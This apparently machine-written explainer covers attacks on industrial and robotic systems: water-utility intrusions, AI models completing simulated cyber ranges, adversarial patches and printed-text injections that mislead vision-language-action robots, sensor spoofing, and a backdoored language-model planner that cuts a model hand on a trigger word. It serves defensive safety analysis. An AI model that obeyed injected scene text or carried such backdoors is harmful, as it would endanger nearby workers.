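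Published counts of the water attacks differ widely because they measure different things. CISA gave the first federal count of targeted systems in August, as reported in SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* relied on unnamed sources. The highest figure, reported in Greig's *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (2026), comes from an industry coalition campaigning for such rules.

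| Count | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 systems | Minnesota community water systems using the targeted technology, 26 and 27 July | State officials, via Nextgov/FCW |
| At least 7 states | Utilities that reported incidents from 27 July, as of 30 July | FBI |
| At least 12 states | Reported attacks on water systems | Unnamed sources, via CBS News |
| More than 100 systems | Internet-exposed water and wastewater systems that attackers targeted in July | CISA, via SecureWorld |
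| "Hundreds" of systems | Attacks on water systems in at least 12 states | Industry coalition, via Greig |

None of these figures counts disrupted water supplies. An attack on a controller that only monitors a tank can cause little more than a gap in the records, and the FBI wrote that only some of the activity had degraded water operations. The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, so even several hundred attacks would have reached well under 1% of them.

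The August advisory, the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), describes an earlier stage of attack. In it, five agencies warn that unnamed attackers have been searching for exposed Siemens controllers and testing ways into them, using scripts they generated with AI and disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The targeted models include Siemens's safety controllers. The attackers have read from and written to controllers' memory, which the agencies interpret as reconnaissance and probable preparation for later disruption. The agencies warn of possible safety incidents and equipment damage but do not report any.

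The NSA and its partners write that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time that such scripts require. They give no measurements and do not explain how they recognised the scripts as AI-generated. Controlled tests provide better evidence of what AI can do here.

### AI in simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out an attack from first entry to final objective. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

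Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower when AISI first tested it in the spring of 2026. The institute cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model to be bad at attacking operational technology, which is sensible because a model that gets stuck at an early step never reaches the later ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed to complete Cooling Tower, though it finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

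In AISI's tests in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported these results from the institute's blog. No model had completed both ranges before. With only ten attempts, a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker who can easily try again needs only one success, so the change from no successes to some matters more to a defender than the exact rate.

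Later models are probably stronger. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports an average success rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated multi-stage attacks, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That benchmark isn't specific to industrial control, so it is weak evidence of how Astra would do on Cooling Tower.

A model that can complete a cyber range may still be unable to wreck a real plant. Stuxnet's developers knew how Natanz's centrifuges failed, but a model that can send commands to a PLC may not know which command would break the machine the PLC controls. The July attackers, however, flooded sites and cut water pressure by changing little more than addresses and passwords. In the near term, AI may matter most by letting more people attempt such simple attacks.

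### Why failure statistics leave attackers out

Engineers estimate failure rates by counting past failures. A manufacturer might follow 10,000 valves for a year, record how many stick, and expect a similar share to stick the next year, because corrosion and dirt will affect them in much the same way. The dangerous-failure rates used for safety integrity levels are based partly on data like these.

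Attacks have no comparable rate. Someone counting attacks on the Saudi plant's type of safety controller before 2017 might well have found none, and could have concluded that the risk was negligible. The number of attacks also changes with politics. The FBI and its partners attribute the recent escalation in Iranian-affiliated campaigns to Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel, which valve data could not have predicted.

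An attacker can also disable a safety function and then create the danger it was meant to stop. When a safety function fails by chance, harm follows only if something dangerous happens before anyone repairs it. Risk calculations usually treat these two events as unrelated, which is wrong when an attacker causes both.

The damage to the arithmetic is worst where engineers rely on redundancy. Suppose a vessel has two shutdown channels, each with its own sensor, logic and valve, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same demand is

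0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

A common-cause failure is one in which a single event disables several parts that were supposed to fail independently. The cause can be ordinary, such as a flooded cabinet or a technician who miscalibrates both sensors in the same way. Engineers allow for this with a beta factor, the share of each channel's failures that also disable the other channel. If each of two channels has a 0.001 chance of failing and the beta factor is 5%, the chance of losing both is about 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000. That is about fifty times the one-in-a-million chance if the failures were independent.

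Suppose engineers program both channels from one workstation. Let c be the chance that, when a demand comes, an intruder controls the workstation and has disabled both channels. Ignoring ordinary common causes, the chance that both channels fail is roughly c + 0.000001. If c is one in 1,000, the vessel loses its protection about once in 1,000 demands. With a single channel, it would lose protection about twice in 1,000 demands, so the second channel only halves the risk instead of cutting it a thousandfold.

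Nobody can measure c well. To keep the claim of one in a million, the owner would have to show that c is far below that, and no record of past attacks could support such a number. It is more useful to remove the shared cause. Buying the channels from two manufacturers protects against a design fault in one of them, but not against an attack through a laptop that programs both. Separate workstations, a key switch kept in the "run" position, and a network divided into zones all help. A channel with no software removes this route altogether.

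### Can an insecure system be safe?

Some engineers hold that a system that is not secure cannot be safe. The Natanz attack supports this view, since the plant's protection system ran on the controllers that the worm had taken over. So does the case of the Saudi plant, which got through two intrusions because the attackers made mistakes. The claim also holds for a PLC that contains both the normal control program and the shutdown logic, since anyone who can rewrite one can rewrite the other, and for the warehouse robot as long as an intruder on a laptop can shrink the scanner's protective zone.

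A boiler's spring-loaded relief valve opens when the steam pushes harder than the spring, without needing a sensor reading or signal. An intruder who controls every computer on the site can ruin a week's production but cannot hold the valve shut. At Natanz, the exhaust valves depended on electronic readings, so falsifying those readings was enough to keep them closed. A hard-wired emergency stop works similarly to the relief valve, because its button physically opens the circuit that powers the motors. If the warehouse adds a bumper strip wired into the same circuit, contact will cut the robot's drive power, whatever its software is doing. A waterworks can also limit harm through physical design by fitting a dosing pump too small to deliver a poisonous amount of a chemical.

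These protections have limits that an attacker can look for. Engineers size a relief valve for the worst case they consider credible, which may not include every inlet opening at once. The valve also doesn't protect against a wrong mixture or a toxic leak. A hard-wired stop helps only if stopping is safe, and it may not be safe for a water utility, because people need the pressure in the pipes. Some of the July attackers caused a hazard just by locking operators out.

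The claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it is true of any hazard for which every adequate protection depends on something an intruder can reach. An assessor can consider each hazard, assume that an intruder controls every programmable device, and ask what would still prevent the harm. On the warehouse robot, a hard-wired bumper might limit a collision with someone's legs if it triggers early enough and the brakes engage without power. Nothing comparable stops the arm from dropping a box on a packer's head, so protecting the packer from that hazard depends on keeping intruders out.

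## Attacks on what a robot perceives and is told

An attacker can interfere with a robot without breaking into its computers, by placing something in view of its cameras. For example, a visitor who leaves a printed sheet on a warehouse shelf changes the images that the robot's policy uses to compute its movements. Other attackers can influence the policy months earlier, through the data its developers train it on, or take over the robot's software by radio from the next room.

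The motors can then work perfectly and still cause an accident. Attackers try to cause perception errors on purpose, but Yang and colleagues cite one that happened without an attacker. An autonomous taxi's perception software misclassified a situation in San Francisco, so the planner pulled the car over instead of keeping it still, and the car dragged a pedestrian across the street.

### Small changes with large effects

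An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly in order to change a model's output. Let f be a model that names the object in an image, and let x be the image, written as a list of colour values between 0 and 1. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, often defined as the largest change to any single colour value, and ε is the limit on it. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a paper on attacks against vision-language-action models, sets ε at 2/255 for changes to individual images. Cameras usually record each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255, so no value changes by more than 2, which is too little for people to see.

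A robot's policy outputs movements rather than labels, and almost any change δ to the images O alters those movements a little. A more useful condition for a successful attack is therefore ‖π(O + δ, l, s) − π(O, l, s)‖ > τ, where τ is a tolerance, such as the clearance between the gripper and the shelf.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because a model adds up so many of them. A very simple model might multiply each colour value in an image by a weight and sum the results. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, an attacker can raise the sum by about 11.8 by shifting each value by 2/255, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Random noise of the same size typically changes the sum by about 0.03, because it mostly cancels out. Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond to very small changes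 in roughly this way.

Someone standing in the aisle can't edit the robot's pixels. They can put up a patch, a printed pattern that may use any colours but covers only a small part of the scene. As the robot approaches, the patch grows in the image, tilts and passes through shadow. At twice the distance it fills a quarter as many pixels, so fine detail disappears. A pattern that works in one photograph may therefore fail a second later. To find one that lasts, researchers look for the patch p that maximises an average:

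E_ξ [ D(π(O), π(O with p, seen under conditions ξ)) ].

D measures how far the robot's computation departs from normal, and ξ stands for randomly chosen viewing conditions. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied the patch's rotation, brightness and contrast. They also calculated how the patch would look to two cameras at once, including where nearer objects would hide it.

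### Printed patches against robot arms

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports the clearest test on real hardware. The researchers ran OpenVLA-7B, an openly available model, on an industrial arm with an overhead camera and placed an 18-centimetre printed square, the adversarial patch, in the workspace. The robot attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. The patch reduced the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other. Those drops are far too large to be chance, although even without the patch the robot failed 28% of its attempts at the first task, which is too often for warehouse use.

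Any colourful square might confuse a policy that has never seen one, so a good experiment also tests an ordinary patch. Liu and colleagues did this in simulation, with 400 attempts for each policy under each condition. They designed their patch using one policy, FastWAM, then tried it on another, LaWAM, without access to LaWAM's internals. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) also tested attacks without such access, using both simulated and physical patches. The table gives the share of tasks that each robot failed.

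| Experiment | No patch | Ordinary patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, FastWAM | 4.5% | 38% | 68% |
| Liu and colleagues, LaWAM | 1% | 8% | 63% |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight*, no access to the model's internals | 23.5% | 39.5% | 86% simulated, 79% physical |

More than half of FastWAM's drop in success came from the mere presence of a patch, whatever its pattern. On one group of tasks that depended on where objects stood, a random patch cut its success to 55%, and one of the two optimised patches left it at 58%. This is distribution shift, which a worker's poster could cause by accident. LaWAM better illustrates a deliberate attack. In one group of 100 attempts, it completed every task beside a random patch but only 16 beside an optimised one.

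The patch in these simulations lay on the surface beneath an object, and the attacker could move the same patch to choose which object the robot mishandled. Liu and colleagues got exact camera positions and depths from the simulator, but an attacker visiting a warehouse would have to estimate them. The attacker may not need access to the robot's own model, though. If the manufacturer adapted it from a published model, the attacker can practise on the published one.

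*Hidden in Plain Sight* also demonstrates the patch on a real arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. When the researchers inserted the patch into the camera's view, the arm moved to a position they had chosen and stayed there. When they removed it, the arm resumed its work. Stopping like this would be hazardous if the arm were holding a heavy box above a packer.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* points out that a real robot's path smoothing and mechanical redundancy can partly compensate for disturbed decisions. The paper's own patch still made a physical robot fail in every run the researchers tried, though they present this result as qualitative. In the warehouse, dirt, glare or a passing trolley would sometimes stop a patch from working, but the attacker could leave it up for a week while a whole fleet with the same model weights drove past.

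Adversarial training is the main defence within the model. Developers look for the change that harms the model most, then adjust its weights θ to reduce the resulting error L:

minimise over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ) ].

Adversarial training mainly protects against the kinds of change that developers include in it. A patch recolours a small area completely, so training against two-step changes across the whole image may do little to stop it. The method also takes much more computation and often reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Without a mathematical proof, a model's resistance to every attack its developers tried is weak evidence that it will resist a new one.

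### Words in the scene

Attackers can also use printed text. A vision-language-action model processes camera images together with the supervisor's instruction, so it may act on words printed on a sheet as if they were part of that instruction.

Four researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design tested whether printed sheets placed in front of a robot arm's camera could mislead three vision-language models, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They ran 5,670 trials, according to Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026), a news report in Arabic. Some sheets were ordinary signs, while others redefined the task, claimed to come from someone in authority or directly contradicted the robot's orders. The models differed in how easily the sheets misled them, and some of the sheets that claimed authority or contradicted the orders had high success rates.

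VicOne, a company that sells security for vehicles and robots, demonstrated a similar attack at a conference in Taiwan. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a robot dog trained to make a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and to take up a fighting pose when it saw a boxer. A researcher laid a flyer with bold words about combat over the woman's picture, and the dog threw a punch. A single demonstration by a vendor shows that the effect is possible, but not how often it would happen.

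Authenticated messages, which let a robot verify who sent an order, can't stop this attack because the supervisor's order is genuine and the misleading sheet reaches the model through the camera. Engineers could blank out all text in the images before the model receives them, but then the robot couldn't read box labels. They could also have a separate program reject any movement that doesn't fit the current job, but the sheet might still send the robot to the wrong shelf within that job.

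Arab 48 also reports research in which the safeguards that should make such models refuse dangerous tasks proved unreliable.

### False echoes and false positions

Attackers can also send false signals to sensors other than cameras. A lidar measures distance by sending out a laser pulse and timing its echo. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo returns. If an attacker fires a laser at the sensor so that a pulse arrives 10 nanoseconds before the real echo, the surface appears 1.5 metres closer than it is.

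In 2019 Yulong Cao and colleagues attacked the lidar perception in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, by injecting false points into its data. They reported that about 75% of attempts made the software detect a vehicle that was not there. In simulated driving, the phantom vehicle made the car brake hard or kept it waiting at a green light. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses to make it harder for outsiders to predict. Flooding the sensor with pulses can still hide real objects, which endangers pedestrians more than a phantom vehicle does.

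The warehouse robot's safety scanner also times laser echoes. Manufacturers design such scanners to stop the machine when strong light blinds them, so a crude attack with a bright light would halt the robot. Their tests cover sunlight, lamps and other scanners, but not an attacker who times laser pulses to imitate an empty floor.

Robots and drones often rely on satellite navigation outdoors. The signals are faint when they reach the ground, so an attacker with a nearby transmitter can overpower them with imitations. Once the receiver follows the imitations, the attacker gradually shifts the position the receiver computes. In 2013, a team from the University of Texas at Austin did this to a yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent. The yacht turned off course while its instruments showed it going straight.

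Engineers can expose many false signals by comparing sensors that work on different principles. If the satellite position jumps 5 metres while the wheel sensors record only half a metre of travel, the robot should treat the satellite position as unreliable. If the lidar detects an obstacle in an aisle that appears empty in the camera image, the robot can slow down. An attacker may then be able to halt the warehouse with a cheap laser, but the robots would at least fail safely.

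A false satellite position is harder to detect when it shifts slowly. If a robot's position estimate from its wheels drifts by up to 1 metre a minute, an attacker can shift the satellite estimate by half a metre a minute and stay within the expected difference between the two estimates. Europe's Galileo satellites now authenticate the navigation data they broadcast, so a suitable receiver can reject forged data, but an attacker can still record genuine signals and replay them late.

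Older robots compute an intermediate result, such as "person, 2 metres ahead", which engineers can check against a depth sensor. A vision-language-action model turns images into movements and may never output the person's position, leaving engineers nothing to compare with the sensor reading. A depth sensor can still detect that the arm is about to hit something, but not that an adversarial patch has made the robot pick up the wrong box.

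### Poisoned data and altered models

In data poisoning, an attacker plants misleading examples in a model's training data. Suppose developers collect 20,000 demonstrations of box handling from several contractors, and one contractor slips in 200 in which a yellow sticker is visible and the gripper opens early. Training reduces the error on all the demonstrations, so the policy may learn to handle boxes normally but open the gripper early when a yellow sticker is in view.

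Ordinary testing is poor at finding such a backdoor, because testers have no reason to include a sticker that looks harmless.

Researchers at Binghamton University built this kind of behaviour into language models that plan a robot's tasks. Head Topics' *Researchers Warn AI Hacked Robots Can Attack Users, Develop Defense* reports that when a request to cut an apple included a trigger word, the robot cut a model hand instead. The attack matters to companies that obtain their models from someone else. As a defence, the team had another language model check each step of a plan against the goal and the changing surroundings. Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, calls this defence "reasonably accurate", but a safety function needs considerably higher accuracy.

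An intruder could also replace the finished model file instead of tampering with the training data. Signed software prevents that, as long as the key stored in the robot can verify signatures but not create them. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a notice from a group of security researchers in Texas, describes update files from the Chinese robot maker Unitree that depended on a key built into the product. Someone with that key could alter an update and the robot would still accept it.

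*CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), covers all of Unitree's current products as of 26 February 2026. An attacker would have needed a way to deliver an altered file, and no method of doing so unnoticed was public at the time. AHA! recommended signature checks.

Signatures don't help if the poisoned demonstrations went into the official policy, because the manufacturer will sign the backdoor along with everything else. Developers need records of where each demonstration came from and checks on suppliers to guard against poisoning. Robots should also reject old signed versions with known flaws, or an intruder can reinstall one.

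### Forged messages inside the robot

A robot's computers exchange messages about joint positions, goals and motor commands. Designers have often trusted these messages because they came from inside the machine, but a wireless link can give outsiders access to this traffic. NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) records such a flaw in several versions of the software on Unitree's four-legged Go2 robot. Anyone on the same network could join the traffic without proving who they were and send program code, which the robot would store.

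To authenticate a message, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from it, and the receiver checks the code before acting. A counter in each message lets the receiver reject an old command, such as "drive forward", that an attacker has recorded and sent again. Neither measure helps if an attacker takes over the sender, such as a warehouse's ordering system, because its false orders will have valid codes.

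### Flaws in robots already on sale

Most of the attacks on learned components above took skill and preparation, but several commercial robots have had simpler problems. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of four Unitree models, the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaw gave anyone within radio range complete control, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. All the robots accepted the same built-in keys.

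The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) records that in July the company said a fix might take years. The researchers told IEEE Spectrum that it then stopped replying. On 29 September, nine days after publication, Unitree stated that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon. AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates did not address the flaw. Both statements could be true, since Unitree had promised the updates for later, but Go2 owners were still exposed. The following February, AHA! published the flaw in Unitree's update files without notifying the company first, citing its past hostility.

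Unitree handled the next case better. Olivier Laflamme spent about three months examining its G1 robot and found two ways to take full control, one of which started over Bluetooth. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an intruder could have swapped the AI models or disabled collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 40 kilograms. Laflamme showed that the attack could spread from one robot to another, but he had only two, in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread in a building full of them.

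Unitree fixed the part of the flaw in its cloud service within about two months of Laflamme's report and paid him a reward, but the robot's own software took longer to fix. When Laflamme published his findings in late August 2026, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) noted that nobody had verified a fixed version. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) said in December that an update of 1 September reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked it.

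A maker can repair its cloud service for every customer at once. SharkNinja did so in July 2026, after a researcher found that one of its Shark robot vacuums could send commands to others. A fix to firmware, the software stored on the robot itself, protects a robot only after its owner installs the new version.

*Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes three serious flaws in a four-legged robot sold to armed forces and security teams. Someone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could watch its cameras, steer it and operate its emergency stop without logging in. An attacker on the local network could also disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control, so a stop button on the operator's tablet would not work. INCIBE reported no solution in July, and Modern Robotics & A.I.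 repeated this in December.

Established makers of industrial robot arms also have such flaws, but they tend to have a routine for handling them. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* reports that Universal Robots, a Danish company whose arms work alongside people, patched a critical flaw in its operating software. The company and CISA both published advisories.

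In a database that the Robotic Hacking Community launched in December 2026, 127 of the 255 flaws specific to robots (just under 50%) had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Some of the others may have unconfirmed fixes, but a warehouse can't assume that a patch will exist when it needs one. The group judged that 81 of the 255 flaws could seriously affect physical safety. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised Unitree owners to connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and to turn Bluetooth off.

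## Analysing safety and security together

A list of known flaws helps an owner decide what to patch, but designers of a new robot need requirements before anyone has found its flaws. Safety engineers and security engineers each have ways to derive those requirements, and each group tends to miss problems the other would find.

### From harm to causes, from assets to attackers

Hazard analysis starts from harm. For the warehouse robot, a safety engineer might begin with a broken leg, identify the hazard (the robot is driving towards a person who is closer than its stopping distance) and look for everything that could cause it. A fault tree, one common tool, puts the accident at the top and splits it into causes joined by AND and OR, down to events such as a worn brake pad. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the engineer works upwards, listing the ways each part can fail and tracing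 the effects.

Threat analysis starts from assets, the things an attacker might want to steal, alter or block. ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles released in August 2021, calls its version threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). 42how's *An Introduction to ISO/SAE 21434 Automotive Cybersecurity Standard (Part II)* (2021) divides it into seven steps. Warehouse robots fall outside the standard, but the steps carry over easily:

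1. Name an asset, such as the settings of the scanner's protective zone.
2. Describe a threat scenario: someone shrinks the zone.
3. Rate the impact, which is severe because a packer could break a leg.
4. Trace an attack path, for example from an infected email to the maintenance laptop and on to the scanner.
5. Rate how feasible that path is, given the time, skill, inside knowledge and equipment it takes.
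6. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk level.
7. Decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk.

Feasibility replaces the probability used in a safety analysis, but it measures how hard an attack is, not how often one will happen. Analysts can also disagree about the ratings. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), the standard gives only general steps, so several projects have developed their own detailed methods.

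Some items concern only one analysis, such as a worn brake pad for the hazard analysis or the camera recordings for the threat analysis. The zone settings would probably appear in both, but with different causes. The safety engineer may think of a technician typing 0.3 metres instead of 0.8 and ask for a confirmation prompt on the laptop, but that prompt would not stop an intruder who controls the laptop.

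### Zones, conduits and security levels

For industrial plant, security engineers mostly use IEC 62443, a series of standards for automation and control systems. Engineers using it divide the system into zones (groups of equipment with the same security needs) and conduits (the permitted communication routes between zones). In the warehouse, the scanner, safety controller and brakes could form one zone, the learned policy's computer and cameras another, and the ordering system a third. The conduit out of the safety zone might carry only status messages, so that nothing on the policy's computer can write to the scanner. The series also recommends separating equipment that people connect temporarily, so the maintenance laptop would get its own zone.

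The owner then uses a risk assessment to set a target security level for each zone and conduit.

| Security level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or unintentional misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate misuse by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Sophisticated means, with moderate resources, knowledge of automation and moderate motivation |
| 4 | Sophisticated means, with extensive resources, knowledge of automation and high motivation |

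Security levels and safety integrity levels (SILs) both run from 1 to 4, but nobody can convert one into the other. A SIL limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously, while a security level describes the kind of attacker a zone should withstand, and "moderate motivation" does not correspond to any number of successful attacks per hour. A stopping function with SIL 3 hardware may sit in a zone that an unskilled attacker could enter.

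Safety and security levels also differ in how they change over time and how they combine. Brakes wear gradually, but a zone's actual resistance to attack can drop sharply on the day someone publishes a flaw in its firewall. Two independent stopping channels can have a much lower failure rate than one, but a second firewall of the same model adds little because the same attack works on both. IEC 62443 applies its security levels requirement by requirement, so calling a whole robot "SL 3" is a loose use of the term.

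### STPA, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, illustrate this with the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs, sensors on the legs produced brief false signals, as engineers knew they would. The landing software interpreted the signals as touchdown and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. Every part worked as designed, so an analysis limited to broken parts would not have found the problem.

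The analysis has four steps.

To define the purpose of the analysis, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than about seven to ten hazards. Each is written as a state of the whole system, such as "The robot is driving towards a person and is closer to them than its stopping distance". "Brake failure" doesn't belong on the list because it is a cause.

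The analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. For the warehouse robot, the supervisor and ordering system are at the top, the learned policy and safety controller are in the middle, and the motors and brakes are at the bottom. The diagram also includes the technician who sets the protective zone through a laptop, whom a parts list would leave out. Each controller has a process model, its internal representation of what it controls. The safety controller's model may be only "zone empty" or "zone occupied".

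**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazard.

| Way | Example for the stop command |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No stop while a person is inside the protective distance |
| Harmful when given | A stop cuts power to the arm while it holds a box above a packer |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The stop comes 0.3 seconds late, after another 45 centimetres of travel |
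| Too short or too long | The stop ends while the person is still in front of the robot |

**Loss scenarios.** The analysts work out why each unsafe action might occur, and also why the brakes might not carry out a correct command.

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, shifted attention from the attacker to the structure that lets an attack cause a loss. Their security extension, STPA-Sec, keeps the same overall steps as STPA. In the handbook's version, analysts add the adversary only in the last step, and they do not need to guess who the attacker is first. They check whether someone could introduce a flaw into the control logic, or falsify or block either the feedback or the command sent to the brakes.

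### One missing stop, three causes

One unsafe control action is "no stop is given while a person is inside the protective distance". Suppose the warehouse has also fitted a camera with a learned person-detector, because the scanner's flat laser plane misses people above it. Either device can make the safety controller stop the robot.

One cause is a fault in which cardboard dust builds up on the scanner's window until a dark trouser leg returns too little light to be detected. The process model then stays at "zone empty" while a packer stands in the zone. The requirement could be: *the scanner shall measure how much light its window lets through and stop the robot before the loss can hide the darkest test leg at 0.8 metres.* Engineers can verify this with filters of known density.

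The limits of the learned component can also put a worker at risk. Suppose a worker crouches on the bottom shelf, with her feet above the laser plane, and leans into the aisle. The camera image is good, but the detector was trained mostly on people standing or walking, and it misses her. Training it on more pictures of crouching workers would help, but nobody can list every posture. A safer requirement does not depend on recognition: *beside open shelves, the robot shall stop for any unexpected solid object that a depth sensor finds in its path, whether or not the detector classes it as a person.* The robot will then also stop for a protruding box.

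In the laptop attack, an intruder shrinks the protective zone over the network from 0.8 metres to 0.3. The requirement might be: *the scanner shall accept new zone settings only while someone holds a key switch on the robot in the "program" position, and the robot shall not drive while the switch is in that position. Before each shift, the safety controller shall compare the settings with an approved copy that the laptop cannot change.* The ban on driving guards against the mistake made at the Saudi plant hit by Triton, where staff had left the keys set to "program". The comparison is there to detect changes made by an intruder who waits for a technician to turn the key.

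All three causes result in the same missing stop, but the requirement that addresses one cause would not prevent the other two. STPA also does not let analysts drop a cause because a safeguard exists. Even if the bumper is expected to stop the robot, Leveson and Thomas would keep the unsafe action on the list, since the safeguard may be inadequate when it is needed.

### Attack-fault trees

An attack tree looks like a fault tree but has an attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. Kumar and Stoelinga combined the two in the attack-fault tree, where an attacker's goal can be one of the causes in a fault tree.

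*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) gives the example of a drone that crashes into a person. Either a damaged rotor or loss of control over the drone's path can cause the crash. A miscalculation or lost messages can cause the loss of control, and an attacker can cause lost messages by flooding the radio link with traffic. The analysts had to add "messages get lost" to the original fault tree because it had no event to which they could connect the attack.

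A tree is particularly good at exposing redundancy that an attacker can defeat. Let F₁ be "the scanner's window is dirty" and F₂ "the detector misses the packer". If the robot can hit a standing packer only when both devices fail, the fault tree is F₁ AND F₂. Now let A be "an intruder controls the maintenance laptop", and suppose that technicians use this laptop both to set the zones and to load the detector's model. A can then replace either fault:

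(F₁ OR A) AND (F₂ OR A) = (F₁ AND F₂) OR A.

The scanner and the detector are a single barrier against A, for the same reason that two shutdown channels are a single barrier when engineers program both from one workstation. Analysts can see this without a probability for A, because the right-hand side of the formula contains an attack that succeeds alone. The designers can remove that attack by using two laptops.

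In simple trees, the order of events does not matter. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) describes attack-fault trees as a merger of dynamic trees, which can also represent sequences, such as an attacker silencing an alarm before raising the pressure. The same survey notes that attackers sometimes use a safety response as a way in, for instance by setting off a fire alarm so that a safety lock opens. A tree that ends with the alarm would leave out any theft that follows.

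### Which method finds more hazards

Leveson and Thomas, who both helped develop STPA, write that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, at a much lower cost. Other researchers have reported less uniform results.

The most relevant comparison is *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018), which tested three joint methods: STPA with STPA-Sec; FMVEA, which adds security vulnerabilities to FMEA; and CHASSIS, which works from information flows and the possible activities of misusers. CHASSIS and STPA with STPA-Sec both helped the analysts find more hazards than FMVEA did, but could take longer. These results support the claim about coverage but contradict the one about cost.

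Sulaman, of Lund University in Sweden, and co-workers compared plain STPA with FMEA on a car's forward collision avoidance system, for which an earlier STPA had identified 14 inadequate control commands. The two methods gave similar results. This may be because the system is compact, with a sensor, some logic and a brake, so an engineer who examines each part will also come across most of the interactions. In a review of hazard analysis methods, Ossi Teikari of the Finnish research centre VTT reported that, in some systems, STPA had found faults that traditional methods had missed.

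Learned components may need an even finer analysis. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) presents DeepSTPA, which includes a model's development in the control structure. In the example of the crouching worker, it would lead analysts back to whoever chose the training images. The paper reports a comparison by DeepSTPA's inventors, in which ordinary STPA identified only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA did, but DeepSTPA was more complex and took more time.

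Carreras Guzman, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method*, note that only a few empirical studies have compared joint safety and security methods. Counting hazards is a crude way to compare methods, since a team can lengthen its list by splitting one hazard into five. Knowing which method had found the causes of later accidents would be more informative.

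The people doing the analysis may matter more than the choice of method. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) audited a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system, with disappointing results. They scored the team's analysis against SAE J3307, a March 2025 standard that sets out what an analysis must contain to count as STPA. Of 70 items, the team had not addressed 57 and had only partly addressed 10. The team was talented but had no formal training in STPA and no experienced facilitator.

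The project started before the standard existed, so a low score is unsurprising. Thomas co-developed STPA and Young created its security extension, so they have a reason to blame the execution rather than the method. Still, 57 missing items are hard to explain as a matter of opinion. As a counterexample, they cite the US Air Force, which took about one to two weeks to apply STPA before the flight test of an AI-flown aircraft.

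### When the two sets of requirements conflict

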